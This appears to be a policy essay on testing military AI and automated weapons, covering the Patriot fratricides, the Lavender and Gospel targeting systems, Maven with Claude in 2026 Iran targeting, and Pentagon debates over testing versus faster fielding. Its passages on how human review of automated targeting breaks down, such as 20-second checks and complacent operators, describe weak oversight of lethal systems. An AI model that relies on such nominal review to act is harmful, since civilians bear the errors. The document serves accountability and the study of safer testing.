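Identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which an aircraft automatically answers a coded query, should have corrected the mistake. The Tornado's encrypted transponder did not answer, most likely because of a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery did not have the simpler, unencrypted backup codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had only a limited picture of the surrounding air traffic. They had about a minute to decide and had been trained to fire early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

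American investigators concluded that the crew had followed procedures and rules of engagement, according to the Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The procedures were therefore part of the failure. Testers could have found some of the faults cheaply by flying friendly jets along the planned return routes with their transponders switched off. But a trial with a fully equipped battery would have missed the effect of the absent radios and codes.

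The second shootdown, on 2 April, happened after commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby to prevent a repeat of the first. When a false ballistic missile track appeared on the display, probably because of radar interference, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, says he believes the interceptor searched for a target and found a US Navy F/A-18 nearby.

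A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, described Patriot's operating protocol as largely automatic. Automatic operation suited the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. The task force put the ratio of friends to enemies at about 4,000 to 1. At that ratio, as with the seeker on the civilian road, even a very low error rate can fill the target list with the wrong objects, in this case friendly aircraft. The table assumes that Patriot detects all nine missiles and wrongly identifies some fraction of friendly flights as missiles.

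| Friendly flights wrongly identified | False targets in 41,000 flights | Share of all targets that are friendly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 on average | 4% |

The table understates the number of chances for a mistake, because about 60 batteries were scanning the sky and several could detect the same aircraft. The task force estimated that there were millions of such chances.

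Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,500 flights, but it engaged only 11 targets in total. Showing with 95% confidence that the true rate was lower than this would take about 61,000 friendly flights without a shootdown, more than the coalition flew in the whole campaign, so no peacetime trial could have measured the rate directly. Testers could still look for the individual faults that led to the shootdowns, some of which had already been found.

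### Whether the accidents were avoidable

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write its policies on autonomous weapons, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that testing and better design can make such accidents rarer but cannot eliminate them. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that small failures in a complex system combine in ways nobody foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled, meaning one failure quickly sets off the next, operators have no time to work out what is happening. Testers cannot try every combination of failures, so with enough use an untested one will occur.

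For this reason, Scharre wants a person to be able to stop a weapon after it goes wrong. Operators halted the Patriots after each shootdown, but a fully autonomous version might have repeated the mistake that brought down the Tornado until it ran out of missiles.

Hawley gives reasons to doubt that the person will prevent the first mistake. Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where no airliners or friendly jets fly. Early studies found the mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army initially advised against using it. Then crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. The Army came away confident, despite anecdotal reports that Patriot had nearly hit friendly aircraft, and reduced crews' training and experience. Hawley's 1992 paper warning about this had no effect. An Army specialist who read it after 2003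 told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

An operator who watches a system work correctly for months stops checking it, and then has a minute to notice when it makes a mistake. In Hawley's words, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". Scharre notes that the shot at the Tornado required an operator's approval, and the operator gave it. If a test plan assumes that operators will catch most of the computer's errors, testers need to measure how many they catch when they are tired and have seen no errors for weeks.

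Ding argues that these accidents were foreseeable. Patriot's identification problems had appeared in many training exercises, and the Defense Science Board task force said it was "puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed them. Operational testers had also found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught operators about it. In 1991 a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran caused a Patriot battery to miss a Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew about the error and had written a patch, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the system that long without restarting it. Ding blames a development process in which ordinary users first try a weapon near the end, when its design is too expensive to change.

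He seems right about the Tornado shootdown. Most of its causes were known or easy to discover, and none required an unusual combination of events. The F/A-18 shootdown fits Scharre's account better, since it required a false track, a misunderstood order, an automatic mode and an aircraft in the wrong place. Even then, testers could have found that "ready" meant "fire" without foreseeing the other events.

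Ding's argument relies partly on hindsight. Any large weapon programme has a long list of known faults, and investigators learn which ones mattered only after an accident. Hawley says that specialists in his field can predict the kinds of error operators will make, but not when or how often. Still, Scharre's theory does not specify a minimum accident rate, and the Army could plainly have made accidents rarer. In Patriot's case, an obligation to fix the faults that tests had found would have helped more than further testing. In 2017, Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script.

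### Lavender and Gospel

In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, drew on accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers to report on Lavender, an AI program that the Israeli military used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to +972's text as reposted by iSideWith, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that it had correctly identified a Hamas affiliation in 90% of cases, and the army then approved sweeping use of its lists.

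In a passage quoted by Longreads (2024), one officer said he typically spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. That check would rule out women marked by mistake, but almost none of the men marked by mistake.

The Israeli military says that the program's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It also denies using AI to identify terrorists and says that it reviews targets carefully before strikes, according to Sumability's *Questions Raised Over Israel's Use of AI in Gaza Bombing Campaign*, a summary of CNN's coverage. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that nobody can fully check +972's claims unless the military opens its systems to inspection.

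Even if the 90% figure is accurate, it describes the list of marked people, and a wrongful strike depends on several things that the sample did not measure. The sample's size is a smaller problem, since with 300 people the margin of error would be only about three percentage points either way.

The sample check did not establish whether the people on Lavender's list were lawful targets. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a person could be affiliated with it without being a fighter, and the check would still count him as correctly identified. Longreads quotes +972 as saying that Lavender sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to armed groups. The staff who checked the sample also had to rely on intelligence records. If a record was wrong and Lavender had used it too, the check would not catch the error.

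The figure also leaves out everyone else in the building. Suppose the military bombs the homes of 100 marked people, 90 of whom are fighters. A strike on a correctly identified fighter may still be unlawful if the expected harm to the fighter's family or neighbours was excessive. If the fighter has moved out, the strike may kill only civilians. Careful officers could also bring the number of wrongful strikes below ten by rejecting some of the mistaken identifications. The error rate in the sample therefore gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on wrongful strikes.

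The 90% figure also might not last. A program like this usually ranks people by how closely they resemble known militants, and commanders who want more targets can accept lower scores. A smaller share of the people on the list will then normally be militants, and the old sample will no longer be representative.

A better test would have sorted the marked people into fighters, other Hamas members and unconnected civilians, and taken a new sample whenever the threshold changed. Testers could also have slipped the files of known civilians into the officers' queue to see how many the officers caught in a 20-second check. Measuring wrongful strikes would have required investigating a random sample of completed strikes, which is difficult during a war but has no real substitute.

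Gospel, another Israeli system, recommends buildings to attack. No comparable check of its accuracy has become public. Reviewers checking a sample of its recommendations would need to establish both that fighters had used each building and that they were still using it at the time of the strike.

### Maven and the Minab school

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that US Central Command used Maven, which by then included Anthropic's generative AI model Claude, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That rate, about one target every 86 seconds, does not show how long anyone spent reviewing each one, because many people can review targets at the same time. The Pentagon's 2024 testing manual does not cover generative AI.

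One American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, The Next Web reported. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

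It is therefore not yet clear whether software failed at Minab. If the cause was outdated intelligence, an ordinary accuracy test of Maven's image recognition would probably have missed the problem, because a model can correctly find a building in an image while the database is wrong about who uses it. Testers would have had to run the whole process on places whose use had changed, and record whether the software flagged the old information and whether human reviewers noticed it.

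## Whether testing should expand or give way to faster fielding

The Pentagon is short of the testers, data and equipment needed to test a tired crew, or a whole targeting process fed with outdated records. One group of reformers wants to build that capacity as armed forces adopt AI. Another thinks weapons already spend too long in testing and wants soldiers to have them sooner. The two groups overlap. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the Defense Innovation Board when it called for faster delivery of military software in 2019, and he chaired the National Security Commission on AI when it called for more testing in 2021.

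### The case for building test capacity

Michèle Flournoy, Avril Haines and Gabrielle Chefitz made the best-known case for more testing in *Building Trust through Testing* (October 2020). Flournoy had been the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, and Haines, a former deputy director of the CIA, became Director of National Intelligence three months later. They wrote it for WestExec Advisors, a consultancy with technology and defence clients, so they were not hostile to military AI.

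At a discussion of the report hosted by CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, Flournoy said that the Pentagon had an established test organisation, but one poorly suited to AI. The report listed several difficulties: models are brittle, meaning that a small change in conditions can make them fail; suitable data is scarce; and a model has to work inside a complicated larger system. It recommended that the Pentagon fund research on test methods, create a coordinating body in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and write a framework for testing learned models that demands more evidence where the risk is greater. Flournoy also asked for investment in red-teaming, in which testers attack a system as an enemy would, for example by poisoning its data.

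They also argued that better testing would speed up adoption because, as CSET summarises it, people use systems they trust. A commander who has seen how a seeker performs in snow will probably use it in snow, while one who has seen only the manufacturer's demonstration may not use it at all. This is plausible, but trust does not always depend on testing, since Patriot crews trusted their system without good evidence. Better testing also speeds up only the weapons that do well in it, and it should delay a seeker that keeps locking onto buses.

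The panel was sympathetic, though Ashley Llorens of Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory warned that autonomous systems can be hard to test safely even on a range. Haines herself wondered whether the Pentagon could meet high standards without "stifling" innovation. The Pentagon later made the same argument about trust in its 2022 plan for Responsible AI, which GAO says presents trust as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed adoption.

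RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, published *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. In it, Danielle Tarraf and colleagues judged that AI testing was "nowhere close" to ensuring performance and safety, particularly in safety-critical systems. They noted that the problem extended beyond the Pentagon, which meant the department could not simply buy a mature method from industry.

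The National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created, turned these complaints into practical requests in its 2021 final report. It asked for continuous testing throughout a system's life, test tools that any Pentagon programme could use, and new or improved physical and simulated ranges.

### What the Pentagon built

The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, founded in 2018, had its own testing group. Jane Pinelis, who had earlier run testing for Maven, led it. According to the DoD Inspector General (2024), the Pentagon merged the centre with three other bodies to form the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), which began work by February 2022.

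The new office wrote frameworks that cover the model alone, the model inside a larger system, the people using it, and operational testing. In CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), officials say they want testers without AI expertise to be able to reach "an ~80-90% solution". That is a sensible goal when AI experts are scarce, but the hardest cases, such as enemy deception, are probably in the remaining 10 to 20%.

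The office also paid for the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), a set of compatible software tools, mostly for models that recognise objects in images. A tester could use them to degrade the seeker's stored images to simulate haze or a different camera, search for small changes that cause the model to make errors, and check whether new images differ from the training data. Programmes no longer have to write such tools themselves, though testers still have to check the simulated haze against live trials.

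The Pentagon has carried out much of what the reformers asked for. It now has shared tools, and its testing manual and guidebooks of 2024 and 2025 amount to the tailored framework that Flournoy and her co-authors proposed, although they came more than four years after the proposal and leave generative AI for later. The Pentagon has done less well on coordination and staffing.

The main forum for coordinating Responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a summary of GAO's October 2026 audit. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Four military organisations told GAO that other members could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap. The forum has resumed, but it has no charter setting how often it must meet. As of April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan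 were incomplete. The Marine Corps said it could not use the Responsible AI tools on classified networks, where much of the work on weapons presumably takes place. The Air Force said it had too little insight into the data and algorithms behind contractors' proprietary models.

*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) also reports that by February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten authorised Responsible AI posts. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. The vacancies leave few people to help the armed services apply the guidance. AI testing has not necessarily fallen in proportion, because the ten posts are a small part of the Pentagon's testing workforce, most of which belongs to the services. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to give the forum a charter and address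 the staffing.

The restructuring began in August 2025, when the Pentagon had the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. Some analysts warned that the change would bury the office's work, but Andrew Mapes, then its acting deputy head, said it let the office work faster, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026). On 13 November 2026 the Pentagon renamed it the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The name follows a presidential order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official usage, and it changes no existing AI regulation.

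But the office has become harder to observe. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the office's website now lists only two officials and that spokespeople would not say who runs Maven. An outside tester with doubts about Maven would therefore not know whom to ask.

### The case for fielding sooner

Advocates of faster fielding point first to how long weapons take to develop. The Pentagon expected 79 of its major programmes to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Operational testers traditionally try a weapon near the end of development, when a serious fault is expensive to fix, as it was with Patriot. With software, the version they tested may be obsolete before they publish their findings.

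The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, argued for faster fielding in its 2019 study *Software Is Never Done*, writing that "speed and cycle time are the most important metrics for managing software." The board wanted programmes to release software in small steps and check each step with automated tests, not to test less.

Others have been less patient with testing. In a speech in November 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would rather give troops an "85% solution" now than keep testing in pursuit of a perfect one. His acquisition memorandum that month ordered the department to modernise its test facilities but also to reduce test oversight. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, wrote in *The Defense Reformation* (2024) that the United States was in "an undeclared state of emergency", and blamed a procurement bureaucracy that stifles competition.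 The department's AI office, CDAO, described itself on the *Organization* page of its old website as "shattering bureaucratic inertia".

Cheap drones are the best example for those who favor faster fielding. In Ukraine, drone makers change their software within days or weeks as Russian jamming changes, so by the end of a year of trials, the conditions being reproduced would be out of date. A drone that costs one or two thousand dollars can also miss fairly often and still be worth launching, and its makers can learn from the misses.

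Use in combat is a good way to find out that a weapon misses too often, but a poor and harmful way to find out that it hits the wrong things. Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones a week, and a new jammer makes a fifth of them lose their targets. Operators will notice within days, and engineers can start on a fix. If instead one drone in 100 dives at a civilian vehicle, there will be about ten wrong strikes a week, and operators may never learn of most of them because they lose the camera with each drone.

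The record of Anduril, an American maker of autonomous weapons, supports both sides of the argument. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that more than a dozen of the company's drone boats had failed during a Navy exercise, and that Ukrainian forces had stopped using its Altius attack drone in 2024 after repeated failures. Anduril replied that failures are normal when engineers develop weapons quickly. That defense is fair for the exercise, which was meant to find such problems, but weaker for Ukraine, where soldiers found them in combat.

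Troops can also die because equipment arrives late. In February 2005 Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 mine-resistant vehicles. The Pentagon did not make such vehicles a top priority until May 2007, and in the meantime roadside bombs killed hundreds of Americans, some of whom the vehicles would have saved. The delay occurred because officials had not acted on the request, not because of testing. Once Defense Secretary Robert Gates pushed the programme, testers at Aberdeen blew up sample vehicles while factories were already building more.

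### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 favors faster fielding, arguing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It creates a board that can waive requirements not set by statute, including those for testing, and sets a target of deploying the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release.

The board's waiver power matters for AI-enabled weapons because it appears to cover the duties written specifically for AI and autonomy. Those duties are in Directive 3000.09 and Manual 5000.101, which are department policy, not statute. It is not publicly known whether the board has waived any of them for a weapon. GAO notes that statute requires the operational test office to approve plans for operational testing of major defence acquisition programmes. Those are mostly very expensive programmes, and a cheap drone will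 rarely be one.

The 30-day target is meant for commercial general-purpose models, not missile seekers. It is probably harmless for office work, but Maven has used one such model, Claude, for targeting. Testers may therefore have a month to examine a new model, and they still have no agreed procedure for testing generative AI. A month would be tight even with a procedure, because at ten realistic exercises a day, the 299 error-free trials needed to rule out an error rate of one in 100 would take the whole 30 days. If the model failed on day 20, there would be no time to change it and start again.

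### Cuts to the operational test office

On 27 May 2025, five months after the operational test office (DOT&E) issued its manual on AI, Hegseth ordered it to drop functions that the law did not require or that duplicated other offices' work. He also ordered it to cut its civilian staff, and expected to save more than $300 million a year.

In a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) published in August, members of the armed services committees cite GAO's figures on the order's effects. Authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30 and the number of programmes overseen fell from 265 to 173, so the ratio rose from about two programmes per civilian post to almost six. The order also ended support from a contractor that managed the office's test data, and staff lost access to the data for about two months.

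The fall from 265 to 173 somewhat overstates the loss of oversight. According to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office merged some entries on its list to match how it already worked, and stopped overseeing some programmes' operational tests but still oversees their live-fire tests, which examine whether a weapon can destroy its target and survive attack. The armed services still run their own tests.

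GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff who remained after the losses said they had been given more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings had grown. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. The warning about risk comes from people whose own office had been cut, and no publicly known case has yet confirmed it, but somebody who oversees nearly three times as many programmes will read each test plan less closely.

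Staff also feared that the services would use the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding, to avoid operational and live-fire testing. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 middle-tier efforts, according to the letter from Congress. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

In its latest annual report, published in March 2026, the office says that testers need expertise in software integration and data analytics to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. It also calls for a credible simulated range on which to run the software and hardware of autonomous weapons. The National Security Commission on AI had asked for simulated ranges five years earlier. The office also plans to study which skills the workforce cuts removed, though it would have been better to study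 this before making the cuts.

The same report gives an early indication of how early fielding affects test evidence. Of 28 system evaluations in fiscal 2025, ten lacked enough data to fully assess how well the system worked, how dependable it was or whether it would survive. These evaluations covered early fielding and early tests, so some gaps were to be expected. Of the 11 systems that the office could judge for effectiveness, four (36%) passed, compared with 53% over the previous nine years. This is weak evidence of a decline because, at the old pass rate, chance alone would produce four or fewer passes among 11 systems about one time in five.

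According to the letter, the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July. Outsiders had used them to learn which weapons had failed their tests, and the legislators asked Hegseth to restore the reports.

### Saving time without losing evidence

GAO's December 2025 report is the best evidence that speed and testing need not conflict. Programmes often blame testing for delays, but GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine". Managers promise a weapon based on optimistic assumptions, and tests show that those assumptions were wrong, so skipping the tests would leave the faults in the weapon.

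GAO recommends practices it found at leading companies: involving testers in planning the programme, testing repeatedly in small steps, using detailed digital models of the product, and continually asking for users' feedback. The Pentagon's rules for its software and urgent-need programmes included some of these practices, but the rules for major and middle-tier programmes, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. By August 2026 it had carried out none of them, according to the letter from Congress. Companies have an easier job in one respect, since customers return faulty products and nobody is trying to deceive them. But for weapons too, a fault found in the third month costs less to fix than one found in the eighth year. The Department of Defense says in its AI guidebook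 that early testing avoids "costly rework". The Defense Science Board's *DSB Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) also recommends better digital engineering, facilities and training for testers.

The operational test office itself now wants to greatly reduce, "if not eliminate", the separation between contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests. For the tank seeker, that could mean soldiers flying it over hidden vehicles in the first year, with every group of testers using the recordings, so that no office would have to repeat a trial just because another had run it. Merging the flights this way saves months and loses nothing. But testers would still need to withhold an independent set of images from the developers. Merging that set with the developers' own might save a few weeks, but it would make the final score of little use.

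The same distinction between removing delay and removing evidence applies to other shortcuts. Rerunning stored images automatically overnight removes only delay, as does buying long-lead parts before the trials finish, although the buyer may then have to pay for modifications. Accepting the manufacturer's own accuracy figure removes evidence. When troops need a weapon urgently, task-based certification lets commanders field it first where the evidence is already good, such as against armour at a front line that civilians have left, while testers continue with roads and towns. If commanders keep to that limit, troops get the weapon early and don't use it near civilians before testers know how it behaves there.

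Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who led the Pentagon office behind the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, argues that armed forces have their own reasons to insist on reliable weapons, because a military that tests its weapons inadequately mostly harms itself. Unreliable weapons can lose battles or kill the people who launched them. Soldiers also tend to abandon equipment they don't trust, as the Ukrainians did with Altius.

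Competition can weaken that incentive. Scharre has warned of a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each country fields AI systems before they are ready because it fears its rival will do so first. A government that expects war next year may rationally accept a weapon that works 60% of the time if the alternative is to have none. It may also underestimate the risk, because its rival keeps failures secret and its own officials may be embarrassed to report theirs.

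Horowitz's argument is also stronger for some failures than for others. An army quickly suffers when its missiles miss. It also has a strong interest in not shooting down its own aircraft, yet the US Army left known faults in Patriot uncorrected until three airmen died. The incentive to correct faults is weakest when the victims are civilians behind enemy lines, because the army that launched the weapon may never find out about them. Independent testers are therefore most needed to measure unintended engagements, which an army in a hurry is least likely to look for on its own.
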